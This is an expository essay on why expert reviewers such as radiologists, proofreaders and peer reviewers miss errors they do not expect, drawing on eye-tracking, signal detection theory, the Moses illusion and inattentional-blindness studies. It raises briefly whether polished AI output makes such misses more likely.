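# Why expert reviewers miss errors they do not expect, and whether AI output makes this worse

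## What an expectation-driven miss is and how it is measured

People who check others' work or search images for signs of disease sometimes miss a fault that they would recognise at once if a colleague pointed to it, partly because they expect to find something else in its place. This happens in proofreading, radiology, peer review and programming. It also matters when reviewers check text and code from AI systems, where clean grammar and professional wording may lead them to expect correct content.

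Lee, Lau and Stuckey (2014), in *An endless line on the chest radiograph*, describe one such miss. A 40-year-old man was admitted to hospital after overdosing on several drugs, and a doctor put a catheter into the large vein in his right groin. Doctors do this by threading a thin metal guidewire into the vein, sliding the catheter over it and pulling the wire out. The notes recorded a successful procedure without complications. A chest X-ray afterwards showed a metallic line over the two great veins that enter the heart, with neither end in view. It did not alert the radiologist or the intensive-care doctor, who may have assumed it was outside the patient. Staff removed the catheter but not the wire, and the man went home. He died two years later of an unrelated infection, and the guidewire was found only at the postmortem.

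From here on, a miss means an error or abnormality that was present and that the reviewer did not report. An expectation-driven miss is a miss by someone able to recognise the error, caused by what that person expected to find. This excludes misses caused by ignorance, such as when a student overlooks a guidewire because they have never seen one on film. It also excludes misses caused by fatigue or haste, which would have happened whatever the reviewer expected. The radiologist Michael Bruno made a similar distinction in an interview for Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years*. He distinguished errors caused by working too fast or too tired, which better scheduling can partly fix, from errors of biased thinking and from plain failures to see.

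The guidewire case fits the definition, but it doesn't prove that expectation caused the miss. Lee and colleagues could only guess what the two doctors assumed, and exhaustion could have led to the same X-ray report. A comparison of MRI readings provides stronger evidence. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes how neuroradiologists doing routine readings of scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. The readers were different people, but poor images or lack of training are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

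Expectation usually helps, because without it a reviewer would have to inspect every part of every image with equal care. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, compare the expert to someone looking for a pepper grinder in their own kitchen. The grinder is almost never on the floor, so it makes sense not to look there, but the search may fail on the rare day it is. Experts look at less of an image than beginners do. In one CT study, radiologists searched about a quarter of the lung tissue on average, and the part they searched included about 75% of the nodules, the small round spots that can be early cancers. Experts also learn a lot from a glance. After seeing chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, they classified about 70% correctly.

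### Three points at which an error can be lost

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody, who studied the reading of chest X-rays in the 1970s, distinguished search, recognition and decision errors. In a search error, the reviewer never looks near the fault. In a recognition error, the reviewer looks at the fault but doesn't recognise it. In a decision error, the reviewer notices the fault, considers it and dismisses it.

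Asking reviewers which of the three occurred doesn't help much, because people hardly know where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then, on a quarter of the trials, had to click on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where another person might have looked. Researchers can instead use an eye tracker, which records the direction of gaze. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next, about four times a second.

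Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes during a search for lung nodules and then examined, for each nodule that a clinician failed to report, what the eyes had done near it. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the rule for sorting the misses:

- If gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away), the miss was a search error.
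- If gaze stayed within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error: the reader had not picked the nodule out from its background.
- If gaze stayed longer, it was a decision error: the spot had held the reader's attention and the reader had judged it normal.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The clinicians had therefore looked at or near roughly 70% of the nodules they failed to report. Wu and Wolfe note similar proportions in several other studies.

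Both cut-offs are conventions, and the share of misses in each class depends on them. How far from the centre of gaze a person can detect a nodule varies with its size and surroundings; one estimate put the effective radius at 3.5 degrees. The time limit is even less reliable, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single limit will put some misses in the wrong class. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of searches with several targets, discusses this weakness. The shares also vary with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a fairly small share of the misses in one study of chest CT, and that in a simulated flight through the colon most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

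The CT study in which radiologists searched a quarter of the lungs shows how many nodules a single reader can miss at each stage. The scans held 157 nodules. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the least successful radiologist's gaze covered 100 of them, but the radiologist reported only 47. That reader's gaze therefore missed 57 nodules, and another 53 were seen but not reported. Another radiologist's gaze covered 124 nodules, of which 103 were reported.

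Expectation can cause a miss at any of these points. It directs the eyes towards the places where faults usually lie. It also prepares the reader to see certain shapes, so they may not notice a different kind of object even when looking straight at it. This apparently happened to most of the radiologists who overlooked a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. If the doctors in the guidewire case did notice the line and took it for something outside the body, they made a decision error, and expectation led them to the harmless explanation. An eye tracker could have confirmed that they looked at the line for a long time, but not why they dismissed it.

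### Discriminability and the criterion

A reviewer who looks at a fault and lets it pass may be unable to tell it from a sound item, or may be able to tell them apart but want more evidence before reporting a fault. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of judgement under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each possibility.

Suppose every item gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it looks. Faulty items give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary enough that the two groups overlap. In the standard model, the impressions from faulty and sound items form two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer reports an error whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion,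 c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A higher c means the reviewer needs a stronger impression before reporting an error.

Researchers calculate both numbers from two rates. The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports. Medical researchers call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as faulty.

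d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

For a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0, the threshold lies one standard deviation below the centre of the faulty items and one above the centre of the sound items, so 84% of faulty items and 16% of sound items exceed it. If c rises to 0.5, the threshold is only half a standard deviation below the faulty items' centre and one and a half above the sound items' centre. Hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. The first formula still gives d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so the reviewer is as skilled as before but now misses 31 of every 100 faulty items instead of 16.

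Such a shift can be perfectly sensible. For a reviewer who minds misses and false alarms equally and wants as few of both together as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of items that the reviewer believes to be faulty. With d′ = 2, a belief that half the items are faulty gives c = 0, and a belief that about 27% are faulty gives c = 0.5. The reviewer in the example need only have come to expect fewer errors, which is one way to account for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The higher criterion does harm when the belief is mistaken, or when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, as it can in cancer screening.

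Expectation may also lower d′, for instance by keeping the eyes away from the fault. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, looked for both effects in inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible, unexpected thing while attending to another task. They added trials in which no unexpected object appeared, which gave them a false-alarm rate. People were reluctant to say that they had seen something unusual. Those who denied seeing anything still did better than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. Nartker and colleagues think that inattention weakens the evidence and that people then require a lot of it before they report seeing anything. Instructions or changed rewards can move a criterion, but a loss of discriminability calls for a better way of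 searching or a more visible target.

The MRI comparison cannot show whether the radiologists who knew what to look for saw the lesions better or were just more willing to report them, because every patient in it had a lesion and it therefore yields no false-alarm rate.

### What a planted error can show

In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a document contains, so nobody can say what share a reviewer caught. Researchers therefore plant known errors and count how many the reviewers report. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, describes a large study of this kind with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

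That figure shows how many errors reviewers miss, but not why they miss them. Some reviewers may not have understood the method well enough to see the fault, some may have been in a hurry, and some may have stopped listing problems once they had grounds to reject the paper. Testing whether expectation is the cause requires a control group of comparable reviewers who receive the same error in the same place but have reason to expect something different. If the control group catches the error, it was detectable. Assigning reviewers to the groups at random should make those who are tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the method about equally common in both.

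An early experiment had this design partly by accident. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent referees of a behaviourist psychology journal a made-up study of whether rewards undermine children's interest in a task. All the referees got the same introduction and methods, but their results either supported the behaviourist view, contradicted it, were mixed or were missing. Because of a typing error, the methods described eight children divided evenly into groups of three, while the tables, for referees who got them, showed twelve children. Three of the 12 referees who read results supporting the behaviourist view (25%) pointed out the mismatch, compared with 10 of the 14 who read results contradicting it (71.4%).

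The second group shows that such referees could spot the error, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the first group's misses. Among the referees who saw no results, who serve as a baseline, 35.7% noted the contradiction, much closer to the rate in the group with welcome results. Unwelcome results may therefore have increased scrutiny more than welcome ones reduced it, although the baseline is imperfect because those referees had no table to contradict the text. In the groups with mixed results, 53.8% noted the problem when the discussion favoured behaviourism and 28.6% when it did not, the opposite of what one would predict. Each group had so few referees that two or three people could change its percentage substantially. The referees presumably also hoped for the result they expected, and Mahoney's design cannot separate the effects of hope and expectation.

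Emerson and colleagues later ran a larger trial with deliberate errors, summarised in the European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). The 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedic journals, each assessed one of two versions of an invented drug trial, one reporting a benefit and the other no difference. Both versions contained the same five subtle mistakes in the same places, as Science News' *Journal bias* reports, and the reviewers knew they might receive a test paper at some point in the year. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. The effect is clear, but reviewers missed most of the errors in both versions, so most of the misses would have occurred whichever result they read.

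Reviewers of the positive version also gave higher marks to the methods section, which was identical in both versions. This would fit a raised criterion, meaning a general readiness to let things pass, but counting the planted errors that reviewers caught is not enough to confirm it. The researchers would also have to count how often reviewers objected to sound passages.

If a study plants several errors, a reviewer who finds the first may start to look for more. Hults and colleagues therefore accept only the first unexpected object in an experiment as a test of inattentional blindness. To check that participants can see the object, some experiments end with a full-attention trial, in which looking for it is their only task.

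## How readers see the word or fact they expect

Printed text suits planted errors well because an experimenter can change one word and leave the rest alone. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, Huang and Staub (2021) show their own readers the opening of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with three changes: "the" appears twice in a row, a "to" is missing, and "him" and "help" are swapped. They write that many skilled readers overlook at least one of these.

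The proofreader's error is reading the intended word in place of the wrong one on the page. Anyone fluent in English knows that "the the" is wrong, so ignorance can't explain why readers miss it.

### From print to word

A reader's eyes stop at most of the words in a line. During each stop, the reader identifies the word at the centre of gaze and picks up some letters of the next word to the right, where vision is blurrier. The words already read make some words more likely to come next than others. The reader combines these expectations with the letters, settles on a word and fits it into the sentence, usually while the eyes are moving on.

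Psychologists have disagreed about how much readers guess. Kenneth Goodman argued in 1967 that skilled readers sample a few cues from the page and guess the rest. That would explain why a writer can reread a paper many times and miss the same misprints every time. Huang and Staub think later research has shown that he was mostly wrong. Eye tracking shows that skilled readers look directly at most words and take longer over rare ones. They skip predictable words more often, but they are unlikely to skip a different word printed in a predictable word's place. What is printed therefore limits the effect of expectation, which makes it harder to explain why readers miss plain errors.

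Wandering attention explains some of these misses. Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert found in 2012 that just before readers missed an error, their eye movements depended less than usual on how common each word was, which is a sign of mindless reading. But the errors planted in that study were gross, such as two words swapped from opposite ends of a sentence. Readers miss a doubled or missing "the" even when sentences appear one at a time and the task requires them to look for mistakes.

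### Inferring the likeliest sentence

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi proposed another explanation in 2013, the rational-inference or "noisy channel" account. A sentence, on this view, is a message that may have suffered damage on the way to the reader's mind, through the writer's slips or the reader's own misperceptions. The reader tries to recover the original by weighing up the candidates:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

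The left side is the probability of a candidate sentence, given what the reader seems to see. The first term on the right is the probability that a writer would mean that sentence. The second is the probability that the sentence, if meant, would look the way it does to the reader. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right side gives each candidate a score, and the reader settles on the one with the highest. The claim is that the mind does something equivalent quickly and automatically, without conscious calculation.

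Gibson and colleagues found that readers tend to understand "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it contained a "to" before "the daughter", but are much less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Writers often drop a small word by accident but seldom add one, so the second sentence is harder to explain as a slip.

In ordinary reading, it works well to infer what the writer meant. Someone who typed "the the" surely meant one "the", and a reader who takes it that way has understood the sentence. A proofreader, however, needs to know what is on the page. The same reasoning can be used to infer the printed sentence, but then the only possible source of error is the reader's own perception. Staub and colleagues suggested that readers miss a doubled "the" because they treat the two as one word seen twice, first from the corner of the eye and then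 directly.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a word appears twice by mistake at one place in 10,000, and that a reader looking at a single "the" gets the impression of two once in 1,000 times. Assume too that two printed copies always give the impression of two. A reader who has that impression can then compare the scores:

- one "the" on the page: 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001
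- two on the page: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001

When a reader seems to see "the" twice in a row, a single "the" is ten times as likely as a real repetition, so the reader is right to ignore the impression nearly every time. A longer word such as "swing" is harder to take in from the corner of the eye, so readers should rarely count it twice. If they do so only once in 100,000 times, an apparent second "swing" is ten times as likely to be a real repetition as a misperception. When "the" seems to be missing, either the writer omitted it or the reader overlooked it. If each happens once in 10,000 times, the two explanations are about equally likely.

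Expectation affects the score through the first term. A reader who thinks that doubled words occur at one place in 100 gives the doubled "the" a score of 0.01, against roughly 0.001 for the single one, and now sees the error on the same evidence. In signal detection terms, this reader has lowered the criterion. Gibson and colleagues found an effect of this kind. Readers were less inclined to "correct" an implausible sentence when more of the surrounding sentences were implausible.

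Expectation can also produce false alarms. Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher (2021) gave Hebrew readers sentences in which the verb agreed with its subject only if the sentence was read as having a very unusual structure. The readers seemed to see a grammatical error that wasn't there.

Some of this evidence can be interpreted another way. Gibson's participants had to answer questions such as whether the daughter received something. Huang and Staub point out that a person who says yes may have noticed that "to" was missing and just given the answer that seems expected. A better test asks readers directly whether anything was wrong.

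### What the eyes do during a miss

Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) tracked readers' eye movements as they read 36 test sentences mixed with 72 ordinary ones. Readers answered questions about the content of the ordinary sentences, so that they would read for meaning. After test sentences, they were asked "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Huang and Staub later used a very similar design for swapped words. A small study gave the sentences from the 2019 study to 17 children aged seven and eight.

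| Error | Example | Adults who noticed | Children who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 18% |
| Omitted "the" | jumped off swing | 67% | 31% |
| Two words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% | not tested |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | about 90% | 70% |

The adults almost never objected to a correct sentence, and they caught about twice as many repeated nouns as repeated "the"s. A general reluctance to report errors can't explain that difference. The children objected to 17% of the correct sentences and to nearly the same share of those with a repeated "the". Their d′ for that error was close to zero, which means they couldn't tell the faulty sentences from the correct ones.

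Skipping explains only some of the adults' misses. When their eyes landed on both copies of "the", they still noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Misses of this kind resemble the recognition errors of X-ray readers who look at a nodule without picking it out. Slower adults caught somewhat more of the swapped words (a correlation of 0.34), but the adults read at their normal speed in the sentences where they missed an error. The children read very slowly, often looked at both copies, and did far worse.

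Most surprisingly, readers who missed a repeated "the" moved through the sentence as if it were correct, as far as the eye tracker could show, while those who noticed it lingered on both copies. The same was true of swapped words. An omitted "the" was a possible exception, because readers spent longer on the following noun whether or not they reported the error, though differences between the sentences might explain this.

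This is a problem for the rational-inference account, because correcting an error after perceiving it should take time. Huang and Staub suggest that a reader sometimes holds two words in mind before fitting either into the sentence. A reader who has recognised "on" and "sat" but not yet placed them can settle on "sat on" without pausing or looking back. Nobody has yet built this idea into a working model of eye movements. Recordings of brain activity might reveal signs of the error that don't appear in eye movements.

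Another explanation for why readers miss swapped words is that they read several words at once. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. Participants wrongly accepted 12% to 16% of sentences like "The white was cat big", but only about 3% of sentences like "The white was cat slowly", which no swap can make grammatical. Mirault and colleagues proposed that readers process "was" and "cat" together, without at first assigning either word an exact position, and then use their knowledge of grammar to put the words in the usual order.

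Huang and Staub accept the result but doubt that parallel reading explains it. If readers processed two words together, a rare word should slow them down while they are still looking at the word before it, and most well-controlled experiments find no such delay. Defenders of parallel reading reply that readers may keep track of which information belongs to which word. But when White and colleagues flashed two words at the same time, people seemed able to process only one of them. In a preliminary experiment, Huang and Staub showed words one at a time, so people had to read them in order, and they still overlooked about 20% of the swaps. Parallel reading also doesn't explain why readers miss a doubled "the" so much more often than a doubled noun, and it is hard to see how it could make them overlook a missing word.

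### Which errors survive a search

In these experiments, people read mainly for meaning. Proofreaders looking for mistakes do better, but they find some errors harder to catch than others.

Readers catch a misspelling more easily when it produces a non-word than when it produces another real word. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014), young adults checked single sentences for spelling errors, and a third of the sentences contained them. In one experiment the errors were non-words, such as "trcak" for "track", and participants caught 89% of them. In another the errors were real words, such as "trial" for "trail", and participants caught 81%. False alarms were rare, at about 2% in the non-word experiment and 3% to 4% in the real-word one.

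Participants were worse at telling wrong words from right ones in the second experiment, where discriminability was 2.53, down from 3.05 in the first. They were about as ready to report an error in both, with a criterion, calculated from the average rates, of about 0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Because these were separate experiments, part of the gap may reflect differences between their participants.

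Schotter and colleagues also measured how long people looked at the correct words. Rare words slowed people more when they were proofreading than in ordinary reading. Unpredictable words slowed them more only when the errors were real words, because then they had to check each word against the sentence. People searching for non-words can stop once they know that a string of letters is a word. This suggests that even a careful proofreader who expects only misspellings may miss a wrong word, because they may not check whether each word fits the sentence. The experiments did not test this directly, since each contained only one kind of error.

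Misspellings of common words are also harder to catch. In earlier studies that Schotter and colleagues review, people caught "sleat" for "sleet" more easily than "grean" for "green". Errors that sound like the correct word are harder to catch too. People miss "mail" in place of "male" more often than "mile", which looks similar but sounds different. In other experiments, readers caught more errors in words that were hard to predict from the context than in highly predictable ones, and fewer in function words such as "the" and "of".

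Healy and Zangara (2017) had people read aloud sentences containing either "the the" or "one one" in the same position. The readers left out one "the" more than 30% of the time, but one "one" less than 5% of the time. Both words have three letters, so shortness alone doesn't explain the omissions. The rational-inference account can explain much of this pattern, because readers already expect a common or predictable word and need little evidence from the print to conclude that they saw it.

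Proofreaders also overestimate how well they have done. *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019) found that younger and older adults detected errors equally well and were equally overconfident. The older adults found the passages more interesting, but this didn't seem to help them catch more errors.

### Is one's own text the hardest to proofread?

Levy found in 1983 that people with limited time to proofread caught more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. If expectation hides errors, familiarity should have made proofreading harder. Many writers also expect it to, believing that they are the worst people to check their own work because they read what they meant to write.

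A follow-up, *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the earlier study's design and found that people caught errors in familiar texts faster and more accurately. Its third experiment indicated that they still analysed the letters and the meaning, but more efficiently. Presumably, readers who need less effort to follow a text have more attention left for its errors.

But too much familiarity with a text seems to make proofreading worse. In the first of two experiments from 1993, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread either their own essay, another student's essay that they had never seen, or another student's essay after reading an error-free version of it. The errors included real but wrong words, as in "the best part of student like is socializing". Students who already knew another student's essay did better than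 those who saw it for the first time, as Levy's results would predict, but students checking their own essays did worst. The second experiment, with a delay of two weeks, suggested that this was due to extreme familiarity, and that having written the text had no additional effect.

Later experiments on familiarity, published in 2005, also separated reading from composing. Some people typed out a passage word for word, while others used what they had learned from it to write an essay. Familiarity made both groups proofread faster. It made proofreading more accurate after typing, or after a task that required people to understand sentences without producing any, but not after composing their own text. Composing also made the material feel most familiar, which may have led people to expect certain words.

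In a 2009 study, people detected errors more easily in their own writing than in somebody else's. A computer program had replaced function words in a passage by each writer with other real words, which apparently stood out when the reader knew the original wording well. A change of typescript could weaken this advantage. Two more recent eye-tracking experiments found no significant effect of authorship, even though participants in the second studied their own texts until they were overfamiliar with them. The second experiment did show a weak disadvantage for people's own texts, but chance could easily have produced it.

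Reading a clean version of a text beforehand tends to help people proofread it. Writers check their own text faster, but not reliably more accurately, and sometimes less accurately. One's own text is therefore not always the hardest to proofread. The rational-inference account allows for both gains and losses in accuracy. A writer's strong expectations can override what is printed, but they also conflict more sharply with a word the writer would never have chosen.

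Errors that a program inserts also differ from a writer's own. An author who believes a wrong spelling or date is correct will miss it on every reading, however careful. A colleague who knows the right one may well catch it. By the definition used here, the author's miss comes from ignorance, not expectation.

### When the wrong fact fits the question

Readers can also recognise every word correctly and still accept a statement that contradicts what they know. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first documented this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of such studies, gives their results. When four such questions appeared on a screen for five seconds each, people fell for the illusion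 52.3% of the time. When other people read the false claims as statements in a booklet and judged whether they were true, the rate was 26.5%.

The task probably explains some of the difference, because readers focus on the answer when given a question but are more inclined to check a statement. The booklet may also have helped, since readers were no longer limited to five seconds. In both cases, the researchers checked afterwards that people knew the right name.

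The usual explanation is partial matching. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, credit the idea to earlier work by Reder and Kusbit. *The Moses illusion* describes a process in which the reader first compares the question roughly with what is in memory, then inspects it carefully only if there is a noticeable mismatch. Moses passes the rough comparison because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice immediately. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Reder's research, the reader overlooks the mismatch because the rest of the question activates the familiar story so strongly.

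Several of the experiments in Büttner's table support this. In a Dutch study, people missed 29% of substitutes that were closely related to the right word and 16% of less closely related ones. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, 26% to 46% noticed the problem, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. The word "survivors" was equally wrong in both cases, but a plane crash brings to mind many deaths, which fit with burial.

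Similar sounds can have the same effect. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes how people accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, although Louis was the jazz musician and Neil Armstrong the astronaut. Büttner objects that the two men share a surname, so this may not be an effect of sound in general. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) confirms the role of related meanings but proposes a revised model in which correct and incorrect intuitions compete. On that view, some people have an early sense that Noah is the right name, but the wrong intuition prevails.

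Refreshing people's memory helps only slightly. In a study by Reder and Cleeremans, participants who memorised the relevant facts just before the test missed the error in 34% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% when they had not studied the facts. Drawing attention to the incorrect word helps more. In a French study, readers missed 9.2% of false names when the sentence emphasised the name, as in "It was Moses who…", and 34.1% when it emphasised another word. Song and Schwarz found that a hard-to-read font also reduced the illusion.

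Not all such gains mean people have become better at telling true from false. When Kamas and colleagues printed the wrong name in capitals and told participants that capitals might help, the illusion rate fell from 36% to 23%, partly because participants became more willing to object to any question. Without the hint, capitals reduced the rate only from 32% to 27%, though they did seem to help participants tell true from false.

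People also catch more errors of fact when such errors are common, according to *Memory and the Moses illusion*. A visible mistake of another kind, such as a typo or a missing word, may not put readers on guard in the same way. Hsu and Kaiser (2025) added such mistakes to Moses-type questions in the three studies reported in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*. The added mistake seemed to distract people from the false fact, and the results gave no clear sign that noticing it made them read more deeply.

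### Specialists in their own field

Most people seldom think about the Ark, so the illusion might disappear for facts that a person uses every week. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this with graduate students in biology and history, who had to watch for errors while answering questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. Any historian of the United States knows that the forty-niners were prospectors in the California gold rush.

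The students fell for fewer false questions in their own subject than in the other one, and they were less likely to repeat the errors later as facts. But they still missed some errors even when the wrong word was bold and underlined, so they are unlikely to have simply skipped it. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by a shortcut, such as whether a claim roughly fits what they know, instead of retrieving the fact itself. The shortcut is usually right, and it saves the effort of checking every word against memory.

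This is good evidence that people can miss errors they are able to recognise, since the students knew their field and were told to look for mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how often specialists miss such errors at work. Graduate students have less experience than senior researchers, and these students had to answer the questions while checking them, which Erickson and Mattson's results suggest makes the illusion stronger. Referees and editors only have to check, but they usually have to check many pages on which nobody has underlined the doubtful words.

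## How radiologists look at an anomaly without noticing it

The graduate students who accepted false facts in their own subject were busy answering questions. People busy with one task can also overlook large objects unrelated to it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between players in white shirts. About half the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

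Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the term inattentional blindness for such failures. In their experiments, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After several rounds, another object appeared with the cross, and typically between 25% and 75% of people missed it.

Under the rules that Hults and colleagues set out, an overlooked object counts only if it was entirely unexpected and people could do their task without noticing it. Researchers must also ask directly whether people saw it, or record an action that clearly shows they did. Cases where surgical staff forget how many swabs are left in a patient don't count, because the staff expect swabs to be there.

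### How a task filters what people notice

What people miss depends on their attentional set, which is a readiness to notice certain features, such as a colour or a shape, and disregard others. In one experiment, people followed black shapes around a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they followed the white shapes.

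*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports a large effect of this kind. Participants counted how often squares of one colour, black or white, bounced off the edges of a display. About 29% missed an extra shape that crossed the screen in the colour they were counting, and about 87% missed one in the colour they were ignoring. This helps explain the basketball result, because a dark gorilla suit resembles the black shirts the viewers were trying to ignore. Hults and colleagues expect something similar in radiology, where a reader searching for something light may notice unexpected light objects more often than dark ones.

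A task that requires more attention can also make people less likely to notice an anomaly. In one study, surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay at the edge of the picture. Three of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed a stray suture in the centre. Since both groups saw the same operation, the counting task probably caused the difference in how many noticed the swab.

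Aids that improve performance on the main task can also make people less likely to notice something unexpected. In another study, surgeons and trainees steered a small camera to a target inside a model head. Some had an ordinary view, while others saw the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over it. The outlines improved accuracy, but only 1 of the 15 people who saw them noticed either a loose screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 with the ordinary view.

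### A gorilla in a lung scan

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, tested whether expertise keeps people who search images for a living from missing anomalies they do not expect. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, that the reader scrolls through on a screen. The scans averaged about 10 nodules each, and the radiologists had roughly three minutes per scan.

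The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla on five of the last scan's 239 slices, fainter on some than on others. The gorilla measured 29 by 50 millimetres, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Someone scrolling at an even pace for three minutes would have had it on screen for about four seconds.

Afterwards, the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had noticed. Twenty of the 24 (83%) had missed the gorilla. The eye tracker showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, so most of the misses were not search errors.

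Another 25 people with no medical training did the same task, and all of them missed the gorilla. They also found only 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists. Expertise made the radiologists far better at the search they were asked to do, but most of them still didn't notice something outside it. Expertise may have helped slightly with noticing the gorilla, since all four people who saw it were radiologists. That would happen about one time in 20 if expertise made no difference.

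The untrained group had no experience reading lung scans, so familiarity with normal scans can't explain why they missed the gorilla. The instruction to look for nodules may have been enough to shape what they expected to see. They may also have found the search so difficult that they had little attention left for anything else.

Since only the first gorilla is unexpected, each radiologist could provide only one answer, and 24 answers give a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the 83% runs from about 64% to 93%. Later studies with other groups also found high rates, but with weaker methods:

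- Researchers showed 51 chiropractic students 20 X-rays on a projection screen, three of which contained a gorilla. Between 80% and 90% missed the first one they saw. The range reflects the lack of separate results for that image. The students had also received a questionnaire whose last question named the study by Drew and colleagues, so some may have known what to expect.
- An online survey showed 699 anaesthetists and trainees a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 of them, about 5%, reported it. But the survey merely asked for comments on the case, and some people may have noticed something odd without mentioning it.

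### A missed breast mass

A gorilla is not a medical finding, so a radiologist who fails to notice it has not necessarily done the job badly. Real disease might be harder to overlook, especially because radiologists train to detect incidental findings, which are possible signs of disease other than the one they are searching for. Wu and Wolfe give the example of a lung nodule found in an examination for pneumonia. Radiologists normally have to report such findings, although many need no treatment and mentioning them can cause needless worry.

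In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the gorilla with signs of disease. They asked 50 radiologists to click on the lung nodules in seven chest CT scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a 9.1-centimetre breast mass, which appeared on 17 of the 66 slices. Even so, 33 radiologists (66%) did not report the mass, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest CT scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would notice.

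More radiologists missed the mass than missed the lymph nodes, perhaps because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching for nodules inside. Some may never have looked at it properly, in which case expectation affected where they looked as well as what they recognised. Noticing one abnormality could also have affected the search for the other.

Williams and colleagues then gave a different group of 30 radiologists a list of six possible abnormalities and asked them to mark all that were present. Only one failed to report the breast mass, which shows that radiologists could recognise it once they had a reason to look for it. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of expectation exactly, because the two groups did different tasks and the second group read only two scans. The list also named the abnormality, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a general instruction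 to look for anything unusual.

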